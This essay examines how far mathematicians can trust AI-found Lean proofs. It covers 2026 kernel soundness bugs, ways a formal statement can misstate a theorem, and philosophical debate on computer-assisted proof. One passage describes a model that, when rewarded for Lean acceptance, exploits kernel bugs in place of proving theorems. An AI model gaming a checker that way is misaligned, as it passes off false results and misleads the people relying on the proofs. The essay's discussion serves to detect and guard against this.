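| Kernel missed undefined variables in some definitions (22 July) | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was safe |
| Kernel skipped a type check in some definitions of data types (28 July) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator was not safe; nanoda lacked this fault but had another |
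| Result of an equality test depended on earlier tests (September) | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| Kernel sometimes failed to recognize that an expression was not a proper statement (September) | Selsam, with the same models | Nanoda also accepted the false proof; Carneiro's checker probably would not |
| A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow (September) | Selsam, with the same models | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were safe |

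The fault of 28 July had already led to an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, in a Lean file that Kumar published on 25 July. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, we will eventually reach 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation. When a user defines certain data types, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, and an argument could drop out of it before the kernel had checked it. The proof put an invalid expression there. Nanoda did look at that expression, but Kumar's proof had passed a week-old version with an unrelated bug, which let the expression through. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out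 that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. After Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, the developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

These faults do not seem to have invalidated any accepted theorem. The three that Selsam reported all require deliberately constructed input, according to Lean's September release notes, so an ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger one. Anyone can also rerun an old proof on a corrected kernel, which will reject it if it depended on the fault. Isabelle, one of the two systems used for the Kepler proof, has had soundness bugs too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions.

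But people found all five faults with the help of AI models, and a model that can find such a fault may also be able to use it. If a company trains a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts a proof, exploiting a bug would earn the same reward as proving the theorem. This is presumably why *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends the strictest available checks during such training. Who wrote a proof matters only if the checker is faulty, because it affects how likely the proof is to exploit the fault.

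Some people expect an exploit or a subtly wrong statement to fool experts soon. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a seemingly significant result, and that the proof will pass comparator but contain a flaw that experienced Lean users take at least 48 hours to find. The mathematician can reduce the risk by using current versions of several checkers, since a false proof would then need to get past all of them.

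### Two results accepted on formal grounds

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which has about 17 million lines, with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted presenting it before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof.

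They had good grounds. The formal statement was a short definition that was already in Mathlib and that Alpöge had not written. Xataka reports that dozens of people compiled the files, that comparator confirmed the match, and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs need assumptions of their own, because no consistent system as strong as Lean's can prove its own consistency. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a further check of the complete exported proof with the official kernel was still running on 22 November.

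The mathematician's file is a small fraction of that length, so she should be able to run several checkers too. She has more work to do on the statement. Mathlib already defined the Riemann hypothesis, but she would probably have to define her oracle and the class of algorithms her bound covers.

A 2026 thread about natural latents on the forum LessWrong is a more modest example, with a result more like hers. A latent is a variable that summarizes what two observed quantities, X and Y, have in common. It is natural if it accounts for nearly all the dependence between them, and if X and Y each give nearly as much information about it alone as they do together. The latent's errors measure how far it is from meeting these conditions exactly.

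The participants wanted to show that a latent with some randomness can always be replaced by a deterministic one, whose value is a function of X and Y, without making the total error more than C times as large. The researchers who started the thread once thought they had a proof with C = 9, but others found an invalid step. After working with AI models for about a month, they had a Lean proof with C = 1,771. Other participants then used AI to lower the constant to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7.

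These checks best support the claim that some such constant exists. Before the announcement, one participant had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture without AI. That participant connected the new proof to this statement with a little extra code and ran the result through comparator, so nobody had to rely on an AI system's account of what the theorem meant.

The evidence for the individual constants varied more. For 698, someone posted a report in which Claude Opus 5 described rebuilding the proof from a clean copy and finding only the three standard axioms, a check anyone could repeat. According to the report, the repository's main theorems still gave 1,771, so anyone who checked only those would have confirmed the older constant. The posts announcing 517 and 96 linked to Lean proofs but did not describe a similar rebuild. However, a valid proof for 96 also proves the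 claims for 517 and 698, because an error at most 96 times as large is also at most 517 or 698 times as large.

None of this required the participants to understand the argument. The person who announced 1,771 had not studied the proof's details carefully, and saw this as both a drawback and an attraction of using Lean. Participants still wanted smaller constants, partly because they expected to learn more about the problem from a proof with nearly the best possible constant.

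### What formalizing costs

For a long time, mathematicians had a good reason to stop at an informal proof, because formalizing one took so long. In 2008 Hales put the work at one week per printed page of textbook mathematics. At that rate, the mathematician's 90 pages would take nearly two years, and research papers usually leave out more steps than textbooks do. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* quotes Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn, who estimates that a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, even when Lean already has all the concepts it needs.

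AI has made some of this work much faster. skybrian-links quotes a mathematician who received a 12-page counterexample from an AI model in July 2026 and refused to read it until someone had formalized it. Four hours later, Anthropic's model Fable had formalized it, at about 20 minutes a page. At the same rate, formalizing the 90-page proof in Lean would take 30 hours.

That rate is not dependable, though. Another participant in the natural latents thread spent about two weeks getting Fable to find a proof, then asked it to formalize the argument. The participant gave up after another week of Fable reporting that only a few more sessions remained. After a failure like this, the informal proof may be wrong, or it may be correct but too hard for the model to formalize.

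Much of the work of formalizing a proof comes from gaps in Lean's libraries. An informal proof can cite a standard theorem in one line, but if the libraries lack that theorem, someone has to formalize its proof and whatever that proof depends on. A formal proof can therefore be very different in size from the informal one. The pipeline in *Beyond the Library* formalized the unit distance result in 14,831 lines, while news from Lean's developers mentions a version with 1.2 million, probably because the two versions had to build different amounts of background. Kerger's better bound still lacks a formal proof because the libraries do not yet have the convex geometry it needs.

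## Whether the formal statement says what the author claims

Suppose the mathematician gets a Lean proof of her bound, and every checker she runs accepts it. The kernel has certified a formal statement, a few lines of Lean that depend on definitions elsewhere in the file. Her colleagues will believe the claim in her abstract that any deterministic algorithm needs at least a constant times d² queries. Comparator can only match Lean against Lean, so a person has to decide whether the formal statement means the same thing as the English claim.

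A small example from the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* shows what can go wrong. Someone wants to prove that every prime above 2 is odd, and writes:

```
theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

The hypotheses require p to be a prime number equal to 4. No such number exists, so the theorem is vacuously true. Lean accepts a one-line proof, and the name `primes_are_odd` has no effect on the kernel's check.

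### Five ways to spoil a lower bound

In notation close to Lean's, we could write Kerger's theorem like this:

```
structure Algorithm (d : ℕ) where
  queries : ℕ
  ask     : List ℝ → Ball d
  output  : List ℝ → Ball d

def Solves (A : Algorithm d) (ε : ℝ) :=
  ∀ f, Convex f → Lipschitz f → f 0 = 0 → f (run A f) ≤ min f + ε

theorem lower_bound :
  ∃ c > 0, ∃ d₀, ∀ d ≥ d₀, ∀ A : Algorithm d,
    Solves A (10^(-7) / √d) → c * d^2 / log (d + 1) ≤ A.queries
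```

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all", and an arrow between two statements means "implies". An algorithm consists of the number of queries it makes and two rules. The rule `ask` takes the list of answers so far and returns the next point to query, and `output` takes the complete list and returns the final point. `run A f` is the point that algorithm A outputs when the oracle answers with the values of f.

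Each of the following five changes produces a statement that Lean would still accept with a proof.

If `∃ c > 0` comes after `∀ d ≥ d₀` in the formal statement, c can depend on d and the theorem becomes trivial. Taking c = log(d+1)/d², which is about 0.000007 at d = 1,000, reduces the bound to a single query. Every algorithm needs at least one query because the functions x₁ and −x₁, where x₁ is the first coordinate, have their minima at opposite ends of the ball, and an algorithm that makes no queries outputs the same point for both. The mistake is easy to make because a sentence such as "for all large d, at least cd²/log(d+1) queries, with c positive" doesn't specify the order of the quantifiers.

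The formal statement defines "algorithm" too narrowly if `ask` has the type `ℕ → Ball d` instead of `List ℝ → Ball d`. The next query then depends only on how many queries came before, so the algorithm has to choose all its points in advance and can't do anything like a binary search. The formal theorem is still true, because Kerger's theorem also covers these algorithms, but it is weaker because it leaves out most of the methods people would want to use.

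**Admitting functions outside the intended class.** If we delete `Convex f →`, the algorithm must handle every 1-Lipschitz function, including one that is zero everywhere except for a tiny dip. Every query outside the dip returns zero. At d = 10 and the stated accuracy, the dip could be in any of more than 10⁶⁰ separate places, so an enormous lower bound follows in a few lines. The resulting theorem is true, but it concerns all 1-Lipschitz functions rather than only the convex ones. If we also deleted `Lipschitz f →`, no algorithm could satisfy `Solves`, and the theorem would be vacuous.

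Replacing √d with d³ in the accuracy gives a weaker theorem, the kind that Kerger's Lean proof establishes. He reports the difference, but someone who sees only "verified in Lean" could miss it.

**Relying on Lean's conventions.** Lean's arithmetic functions must return a value for every input, so x/0 is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is 0. Division of whole numbers rounds down. These conventions often do no harm in a theorem about large d, but they can. Kerger's proof allows c = 1/800, so an author might prefer to state the constant explicitly:

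```
1 / 800 * d^2 / Nat.log 2 (d + 1) ≤ A.queries
```

`Nat.log 2` is a base-2 logarithm that returns a whole number, so Lean treats every number in this line as a whole number and rounds 1/800 down to 0. The theorem then makes only the trivial claim that an algorithm makes at least zero queries. If the accuracy were also computed in whole numbers, it would round down to 0 too. That version would be vacuous, because no finite number of queries can guarantee finding the exact minimum of every function in the class.

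A lower bound gets weaker if it covers fewer algorithms, if the algorithms must handle more functions, or if they must be more accurate. Mistakes in the opposite directions make the bound stronger, so they are less dangerous. For instance, if the author accidentally allowed an error of 1, the centre of the ball would always be a good enough answer and the theorem would be false, so she would never get a proof. If she required the algorithm to handle only some of the intended functions, any proof would establish more than she claimed.

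The definition of an algorithm needs the most care, because a method it leaves out could beat the bound. Kerger's definition allows query rules that jump abruptly when an answer changes slightly, and an output that the algorithm never queried. His prompt rejects bounds that hold only for restricted classes, such as continuous, comparison-based, finite-difference or bounded-memory algorithms, and bounds that assume the output is one of the queried points. Each of these restrictions could enter a Lean file as a slightly different type or an extra condition, without changing the word `Algorithm` in the theorem. Even the correct definition here leaves out the randomized algorithms that Zhang and colleagues covered.

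### Mistakes in published formal statements

Researchers test AI provers on collections of formal problems, some of which have contained faulty statements for years. Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, points out that miniF2F, a collection of 488 school and olympiad problems, misstates a problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad. The contestants had to find all real numbers that satisfy an inequality with square roots. An AI system whose proof she shows had to prove only that any solution lies in a given interval, not to find the interval or show that every number in it is a solution. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a repaired edition, miniF2F-v2, whose creators compared the formal and informal statements by hand.

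Formal statements of research problems can also be wrong. In May 2025 Google DeepMind launched Formal Conjectures, a public collection of conjectures in Lean that includes many of Erdős's. Boris Alexeev gave some of them to Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, and describes the results in *Formalization of Erdős problems*. The formal version of Problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. This mistake also interacted with the values Lean assigns to meaningless expressions, and Aristotle found a counterexample that exploited it. Alexeev has also seen reversed inequalities, forgotten zero cases and quantifiers in the wrong order, the mistake that lets c depend on d.

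The conjecture in Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis that its readers had more or less taken for granted. Two mathematicians refuted it in 1994 with a counterexample in which one parameter is 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize their proof, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with numbers as small as 2. Alexeev added the missing hypothesis and formalized the original proof, but made an off-by-one error in the process.

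Problem 124 is harder to classify. In late 2025 Aristotle solved it overnight from the formal statement, with a short and elegant proof. A version of the conjecture that Erdős and three coauthors published in 1996 still seems to be open. Erdős then restated it slightly differently shortly before he died, and may not have noticed that the new version was easy. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* treats this as a faulty formalization. According to Alexeev, though, the slip was probably Erdős's own. In that case, a formal statement can match the published words and still miss what their author meant. The same thing happened without Lean in most of the technically correct solutions in the Gemini study.

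Alexeev found misstatements more common than he had expected. But many of them came to light because an AI system proved or refuted a supposedly hard statement too easily. An unexpectedly easy proof would expose the version of Kerger's theorem in which c depends on d, but would be much less likely to expose a version that covers only continuous query rules, since that version could still be hard to prove. So the known cases probably under-represent mistakes that weaken a theorem without making it easy to prove.

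### Inspecting the unit distance proof

The formalization of OpenAI's unit distance result shows what people check when they audit a formal statement. On 26 May 2026, six days after OpenAI announced the result, Michael Freedman of the company Logical Intelligence emailed Kevin Buzzard to ask him to look at a formalization of the proof by the company's AI system, Aleph Prover. Buzzard and his postdoc Thomas Browning inspected it. Buzzard reports in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that the Lean file proved that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of number theory, but did not prove that theorem, whose proof takes more than a hundred pages.

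Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) describes a 33,087-line proof that assumes two textbook theorems, down from about 30 at the start. It lists three things the company had to check: that the unit distance problem was stated correctly in Lean, that the two assumed theorems matched the textbooks, and that the prover had not tricked the kernel. Comparator handled the last check, and mathematicians did the other two. After the system's first attempt, Buzzard found errors in the Lean statements of the assumed theorems, and the system corrected them in a second round.

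The company does not describe those errors, but even a very small one could have ruined the result. One of the assumed theorems is the Golod–Shafarevich inequality. It relates two numbers for a type of finite group Q: d, the smallest number of elements that generate Q, and r, which roughly counts the relations needed to define it. The theorem is that d² < 4r for every such group with more than one element. If someone had left out the last condition, the assumption would have included the false claim that 0 < 0, because both numbers are 0 for the group with one element. Lean would then have accepted a proof that Erdős's conjecture was false, and also a proof that it was true.

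A month later, on 26 June, Alexeev, who by then worked at OpenAI, announced a Lean proof with no such assumptions, written by GPT-5.6 Sol under his direction. This is the 1.2-million-line version. It is about 36 times as long but leaves less for people to audit, because the number theory is also proved in Lean and nobody has to compare those theorems with a textbook. If GPT-5.6 Sol had misstated one of them, either its proof or the next step would have failed, or the mistake would not have affected the final theorem.

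A third formal theorem about unit distances is easy to confuse with OpenAI's. The repository *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* (2026) checks Levent Alpöge's theorem that for every constant C there are arbitrarily large n for which some set of n points has more than n^(1+C/log log n) pairs at distance 1. This refutes Erdős's conjecture, but OpenAI's theorem gives n^(1+δ) pairs with a fixed δ, which is a larger gain because C/log log n shrinks towards zero. Someone who reads only that Lean has confirmed the disproof can't tell which theorem it checked.

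The order of the quantifiers also matters. If C could depend on n, the conjecture would be trivially true, since n points have fewer than n² pairs and C = log log n would always be large enough. The result is therefore called the refutation of the "uniform-constant form" in the repository. Readers are asked there to audit a single file, `Challenge.lean`, which defines the number of unit distances and states the theorem using only Mathlib.

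An audit like that can be quick. In July Buzzard received a 1,076-line Lean file with a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In less than five minutes he confirmed that the statement used only Mathlib's definitions, that it asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled.

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Timothy Chow points out that many people may already have examined the formal statement of a famous conjecture, but an ordinary referee would find it very hard to make sure that a Lean theorem matches a new theorem in a preprint. The risk of misstatement also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) considers it fairly low for the conjectures it studies, which are about integer sequences, because most of the statements involve only integers and simple operations. The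 mathematician's theorem is harder to check on both counts, because it is new and depends on definitions of an oracle and an algorithm that she would probably have to write herself.

### An audit in five steps

She should start by reading the definitions. According to Lean's reference manual, the meaning of the tick beside a theorem depends on the definitions in the file and its imports, so she has to follow every name in the theorem back to Mathlib. For Kerger's theorem, those names are `Algorithm`, `Solves`, `run` and whatever they use. The proof may be several hundred thousand lines long, but these definitions might fit on two pages. She should also check that she is looking at a theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that users sometimes confuse a statement with its proof, because Lean lets them define and name a statement without proving it.

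It would be even better if the author wrote the challenge file before the model wrote anything. She would then have to decide details such as whether a repeated query counts. She could miss these when reading a finished definition, because readers tend to see what they expect.

Next, she should prove some simple lemmas about the definitions. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers describes such lemmas as a way to gain confidence that a definition means what its author intended. Some should show that the definitions include what they ought to. For example, an algorithm that goes left if the first answer is positive and right otherwise should count as an `Algorithm`, but it won't if `ask` ignores the answers or has to be continuous. She should also be able to prove that the class excludes the function −‖x‖ (minus the distance from the centre), which is 1-Lipschitz but not convex.

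The third step is to check that something satisfies the hypotheses. She can describe an algorithm that queries a fine grid of points and outputs the best one, and prove that it satisfies `Solves`. This rules out the version in which Lean rounds the accuracy down to 0, but not the version without convexity, because the grid works for any 1-Lipschitz function. She could also ask an AI prover to look for a short proof of the theorem or a contradiction among its hypotheses. If the prover found a ten-line proof of a bound that had been open for thirty years, she would have reason to recheck the definitions.

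After that, she should use the definitions to derive a well-known result. In one dimension, an algorithm can minimize a convex function to an accuracy of 10⁻⁷ in fewer than 100 queries by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the minimum. She could not prove this if the definition admitted nonconvex functions, because a dip could then be in any of about ten million places. She should also derive a consequence of the main theorem. Kerger's bound implies that every algorithm needs more than d queries when d is large enough. The proof takes a few lines if c is a true constant, but it fails if c depends on d or if Lean has rounded it to 0. She should also be able to derive Kerger's theorem from her own.

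Finally, a second person who hasn't seen the paper should restate the theorem in English from the code alone. It would help to replace names such as `Algorithm` and `Convex` with neutral ones first, so that this person has to read the definitions. The mathematician can then compare the two versions phrase by phrase. This step can also expose a change of accuracy, which most of the tests above would miss. If her theorem had d³ in place of √d, only the attempt to derive Kerger's theorem from it would fail, and that test isn't available for a bound that is the first of its kind.

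An AI model can also translate Lean back into English. The lecture notes describe a project that used one AI system to search for proofs and another to translate the results into prose as a check on faithfulness. This is useful, but a model given the paper may repeat the paper's claim instead of translating the code. If the same model wrote the formal statement, it may also misinterpret the code in the same way when translating it back.

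### What the audit is worth

Suppose she is 99.9 per cent certain that the formal theorem is true, after running several checkers, and judges independently that there is a 95 per cent chance that it matches the published claim. Her confidence in the published claim, based on the Lean proof, should then be 0.999 × 0.95, or about 94.9 per cent, and running more checkers cannot raise it above 95 per cent. Being 99.99 per cent certain of the theorem would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while raising the chance of a match to 99 per cent would add about four points. Another day spent on the definitions would therefore probably help her more than running another checker.

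These figures are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured how often formal statements of new research results are unfaithful. The probability that her claim is true is a little higher than 95 per cent, because the claim could be true even if the formal statement doesn't match it. If we gave the claim even odds in that case, since her colleagues find d² and d²/log d about equally plausible, the total would be about 97 per cent, but the extra two points would come from their opinion and not from Lean.

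To do this audit, she needs to know the subject well enough to recognize a wrong definition, but she does not need to understand the proof. For example, she must know that allowing only continuous query rules would weaken the bound, and that a theorem at accuracy d^(−3) does not settle the question at d^(−1/2). Buzzard could finish in five minutes because other people had already vetted Mathlib's definitions and he knew what Grothendieck had asked.

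Checking the theorems that a formal proof assumes takes more expertise than checking its main statement. A specialist in discrete geometry could have confirmed that the first Lean version of the unit distance result stated the geometric problem correctly, but might well have missed the errors in the number theory, which Buzzard found. If the mathematician's Lean theorem depended on an unproved hypothesis from convex geometry, she might need help from someone in that field.

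Otherwise, she is well placed to audit the formal statement of her theorem, because she knows Kerger's model as well as he does. She has always struggled with the recursion and the quantity that takes two pages to define, but she doesn't need to understand either for the audit, since neither appears in the statement.

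## Whether one can know a theorem without grasping its proof

Suppose the mathematician finishes her audit and finds nothing wrong. Several checkers have accepted the Lean proof, and she is satisfied that the formal statement means what her abstract claims. A colleague asks whether she knows that every deterministic algorithm needs at least a constant times d² queries. A sceptic could argue that she does not:

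1. To know a theorem, a person must grasp a proof of it.
2. The mathematician does not grasp any proof that removes the logarithm.
3. So she does not know that the bound of order d² holds. At best, she has good evidence for it.

Grasping a proof here means following each step and seeing that the steps lead to the conclusion. This requires less than the understanding Yuen lacked, but the mathematician still hasn't grasped her proof, because she has checked only part of it.

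Mathematicians distinguish strictly between evidence and proof, which makes it appealing to think that knowing a theorem requires grasping its proof. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, remarks that most mathematicians are convinced of it because millions of cases contain no counterexample, but they often say that a claim is not known until someone has proved it. Since nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, the example leaves open whether one person can know a theorem because someone else, or a program, has checked its proof.

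### The four-colour theorem and the Martian mathematician

Philosophers began to argue about this after Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. Kempe had relied on a single region with at most five neighbours. Appel and Haken instead used a list of 1,834 larger arrangements, called configurations (Cook 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*). Any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of these configurations, and the computer checked that it could not contain any of them.

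Roughly speaking, the program went through every way to colour the ring of regions around a configuration and checked that each colouring extended to the regions inside, if necessary after swaps of the kind Kempe used. A ring of 14 regions has 199,291 colourings that differ by more than a renaming of the colours, so nobody was going to repeat the work by hand.

*Revisiting 'The New 4CT Problem'* describes the traditional view of proof, which the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem seemed to upset. On that view, a proof lets us know its conclusion a priori, meaning without evidence from experience. A proof also gives certainty, is surveyable (a person can check all of it), and convinces anyone who understands it.

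In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (reprinted in Tymoczko 1986) that the four-colour proof did not fit this description. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the proof. Mathematicians accepted it partly because they believed that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which we learn from experience. He concluded that mathematicians do know the four-colour theorem, but that their knowledge is partly empirical, like knowledge of an experimental result. So he would agree with the sceptic only that they do not know it a priori.

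To show what had changed, Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars. Their great genius, Simon, at first proves theorems in the usual way. Later he starts leaving out proofs he says are too long to include, assuring his colleagues that he has verified the results himself. He does this first for technical lemmas and eventually for whole theorems. The other Martians manage to prove only some of these results, but they admire Simon so much that they accept them all, with the justification "Simon says".

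Tymoczko did not regard the Martians' appeals to Simon as a legitimate development of mathematics. Yet an appeal to a computer has the same form, because in both cases mathematicians accept a result on the word of an authority. He thought the difference was in their reasons for trusting the authority. We know how people design and test computers, while the Martians have little more than Simon's reputation.

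An AI model that simply announced a bound of order d² would be a lot like Simon. A mathematician who relied on it would be worse off than the Martians in one respect. The Martians had proved many of Simon's results themselves, so they had some idea of how often he was right, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows how many wrong proofs its model produced along with the 722 manuscripts.

In the same essay, Tymoczko asked what we should think if a supercomputer reported a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic, with a proof too long and complex for anyone to understand. Presumably we would suspect the computer first, because we have many other reasons to think arithmetic is consistent. The mathematician's claim is easier to accept because people in her field find d² and d²/log d about equally plausible, so a formal check does not have to overcome a strong belief that the claim is false.

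Swart (1980) answered the critics of the four-colour proof by arguing that all mathematical truths are a priori, however we arrive at them. This may be right about the truths, but the sceptic is asking about a person's reasons for believing them. Someone who has only read about the four-colour theorem in a newspaper believes it because of the newspaper, even if other people could establish it by reasoning alone. Swart also proposed a category between conjecture and theorem, where the mathematician's bound might belong if all she had was an informal proof and a few favourable reviews.

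### Memory, long proofs and colleagues

If knowing a theorem requires grasping its proof, much of what we ordinarily count as mathematical knowledge isn't knowledge. Someone who proved the n·log n bound for sorting as a student and has forgotten the proof surely still knows the bound. The sceptic could reply that having once grasped the proof is enough, but anyone who works through a long proof depends on memory before she reaches the end. By page 90, she only remembers that she checked the lemma on page 3.

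Collaborative proofs are harder for the sceptic to explain, because on the sceptic's view nobody has ever known the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to Easwaran, dozens of mathematicians proved it in hundreds of papers and books, around 10,000 pages altogether, and no one person has been able to follow all of it.

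The classification almost certainly contains some invalid steps, as Easwaran also points out, but there is good reason to believe that mathematicians could fix them. Experts can be confident of this partly because they know what each part of the proof is supposed to do. The mathematician cannot have the same confidence in her informal proof, because if one of its eleven cases failed, she would not know whether a small change would repair it or whether the logarithm would come back.

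*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that most research depends on other people in this way. Its main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and about 50 more collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it was looking for. Many team members would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper, and none could have done the experiment alone.

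In Hardwig's account, B relies on A when B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons are about A, such as A's competence and having done the necessary work. They do not add to the evidence for the claim itself, so any chain of such reliance must end with someone who has that evidence. If results like the physicists' count as knowledge, Hardwig thinks we must say either that a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the claim, or that the community knows it although no single member does.

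Mathematicians rely on each other's word less than physicists do, at least in their own specialities. Easwaran gives the example of a topologist who reduces a problem to a question in algebra and takes the answer from outside sources, but who will want to convince herself of everything in the core of her own research. The mathematician's bound is in the core of her field, so her closest colleagues would not want to take it on trust.

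The sceptic could fall back on a weaker claim about communities, that for every step of a proof, someone must have grasped that step. The classification would probably meet this requirement. The mathematician's informal proof would meet it if ten experts each read nine pages. A formal proof of 300,000 lines could also meet it in principle, since one person reading a line a minute would need about two and a half working years. At that rate, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take about 140 working years, which is not far from the labour behind the physics paper.

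Nobody is likely to do this reading, because a kernel does the same checking much faster and more reliably. For a Lean proof, Hardwig's chain therefore ends with a program instead of a person who has the evidence. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that mathematicians already trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why they should not trust some software too. The comparison is fair about the amount of trust, but we usually trust colleagues because we think they grasp what they vouch for. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, follows Hardwig in asking what people in a social system must be like for belief on trust to amount to knowledge, and we need to ask the same about programs.

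### Burge on memory and computers

Tyler Burge's 1998 answer starts with a mathematician who remembers that she proved a lemma yesterday. Her reason for believing the lemma is still the proof. Memory only keeps the result available, and she does not infer the lemma from a theory about how reliable her memory is. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge calls such a process "purely preservative" because it adds nothing to the justification. So remembering a proof does not turn a priori knowledge into empirical knowledge.

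Burge had already extended this idea to what other people tell us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes him as one of the first to defend a non-reductionist view of testimony. On such a view, we may accept what people say without first collecting evidence that they are reliable, unless we have a particular reason for doubt.

Burge then applied his account of entitlement to computers. Appel and Haken's program carried out reasoning that they had designed and could in principle have done themselves. Someone who accepts its output is therefore relying on that reasoning, much as she relies on a calculation she did yesterday. She is entitled to do so without first establishing that the machine works, though she would lose that entitlement if she learned that it had malfunctioned. If Burge is right, a person can know a theorem a priori even though only a computer has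 carried out part of its proof.

The obvious objection is that we trust computers because of experience. Engineers test them, and nobody would believe a machine that had never passed a test. Burge's defenders can reply that experience may be necessary for using a source without being part of what justifies the result. For example, a reader needs experience to learn English before she can follow a proof written in it, but how she learned English is not a premise of the proof.

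This reply is weaker when results conflict. If one computer accepts a Lean file and another, running the same program, rejects it, we have to investigate the machines to decide which result to believe. But if two people remember a lemma differently, we may have to investigate them too. The comparison could mean that computer proof is less empirical than it looks, or that relying on memory is more empirical than it looks.

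Mark McEvoy sided with Burge in *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs*. He rejected four arguments that such proofs are not a priori: that nobody can survey some of them, that accepting them involves empirical claims about the reliability of computers, that the program or the computer may have errors, and that the computer introduces an experimental element. *Computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics* argues that McEvoy's defence fails, but also finds faults in the older arguments he attacked.

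Tymoczko and Burge agree that people can know a theorem through a computer, but disagree about whether that knowledge is empirical or a priori. The answer doesn't affect how likely the proof checker's kernel is to have a bug.

On a generous reading, Burge's argument covers a language model's output, because the model writes fluent prose that looks like a message from a colleague. The mathematician could then accept the output until she had a reason to doubt it. But she already has one, because mathematicians found a high error rate in the Gemini study.

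### Opaque models and transparent checkers

The philosophers Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey agree with Burge about Appel and Haken's computer but argue that language models are different. Duede and Davey require the computer's work to be mathematically transparent. Appel and Haken understood their procedure and how the code carried it out, so they could in principle have said at any moment which configuration the computer was working on and what it was doing. Nobody can explain a trained neural network's work in this way.

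Duede and Davey imagine a network trained to recognize graphs that can be coloured with four colours. It makes no mistakes on the test examples. Someone then gives it Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases, and it classifies them all as four-colourable. This simplifies what the real program checked, but their point does not depend on the details. We would have a strong reason to believe the four colour theorem, but it would be inductive because it comes from the network's record on other graphs. If the network instead identified one graph as a counterexample and a person confirmed this by hand, she would know from her own check that the theorem was false.

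Duede and Davey then consider an opaque model that stores a proof on a hard drive. The proof is far too long for anyone to read, but every step is in a formal system, and a simple program confirms that each step follows by a permitted rule. This program is transparent, since someone could say, for example, that it is checking inference 15,435, which applies a particular rule. If the program finds no errors, they conclude, we know a priori that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true, even though nobody understands how the model found the proof.

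This is close to the mathematician's situation, but one difficulty is deciding to whom the checker has to be transparent. She has probably never read the source code of Lean's kernel. If she relies on the developers' understanding of it, her knowledge depends on the kind of trust Hardwig described as well as on the checker. She could avoid this by studying a small checker or writing one herself.

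Real kernels are also harder to understand than the one Duede and Davey imagine, which checks a proof exactly as a person would. In one of the faults that came to light in 2026, the result of an equality test depended on earlier tests, so no one could have predicted how the kernel would treat a step by looking at that step alone. This does not refute their argument, because they accept that later evidence can defeat the entitlement, but it suggests that transparency comes in degrees. The less transparent a kernel is, the more reason the mathematician has to run other kernels.

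To conclude that a theorem is true, someone who knows only that a correct proof exists must assume that whatever Lean's logic proves is true. Lean cannot establish this for her. A reader who follows the proof does not need this assumption, because she accepts the axioms as she uses them and arrives at the theorem itself. Anyone who accepts the axioms will probably accept the assumption too.

Duede and Davey's argument also leaves a person to decide what the theorem means. Hardwig asks whether he could know that a quark is a fundamental particle because a physicist told him so, when he has no idea what a quark is. Someone who accepted a Lean theorem without reading its definitions would be in a similar position. The mathematician avoids this problem because her audit required her to understand exactly what the theorem claims.

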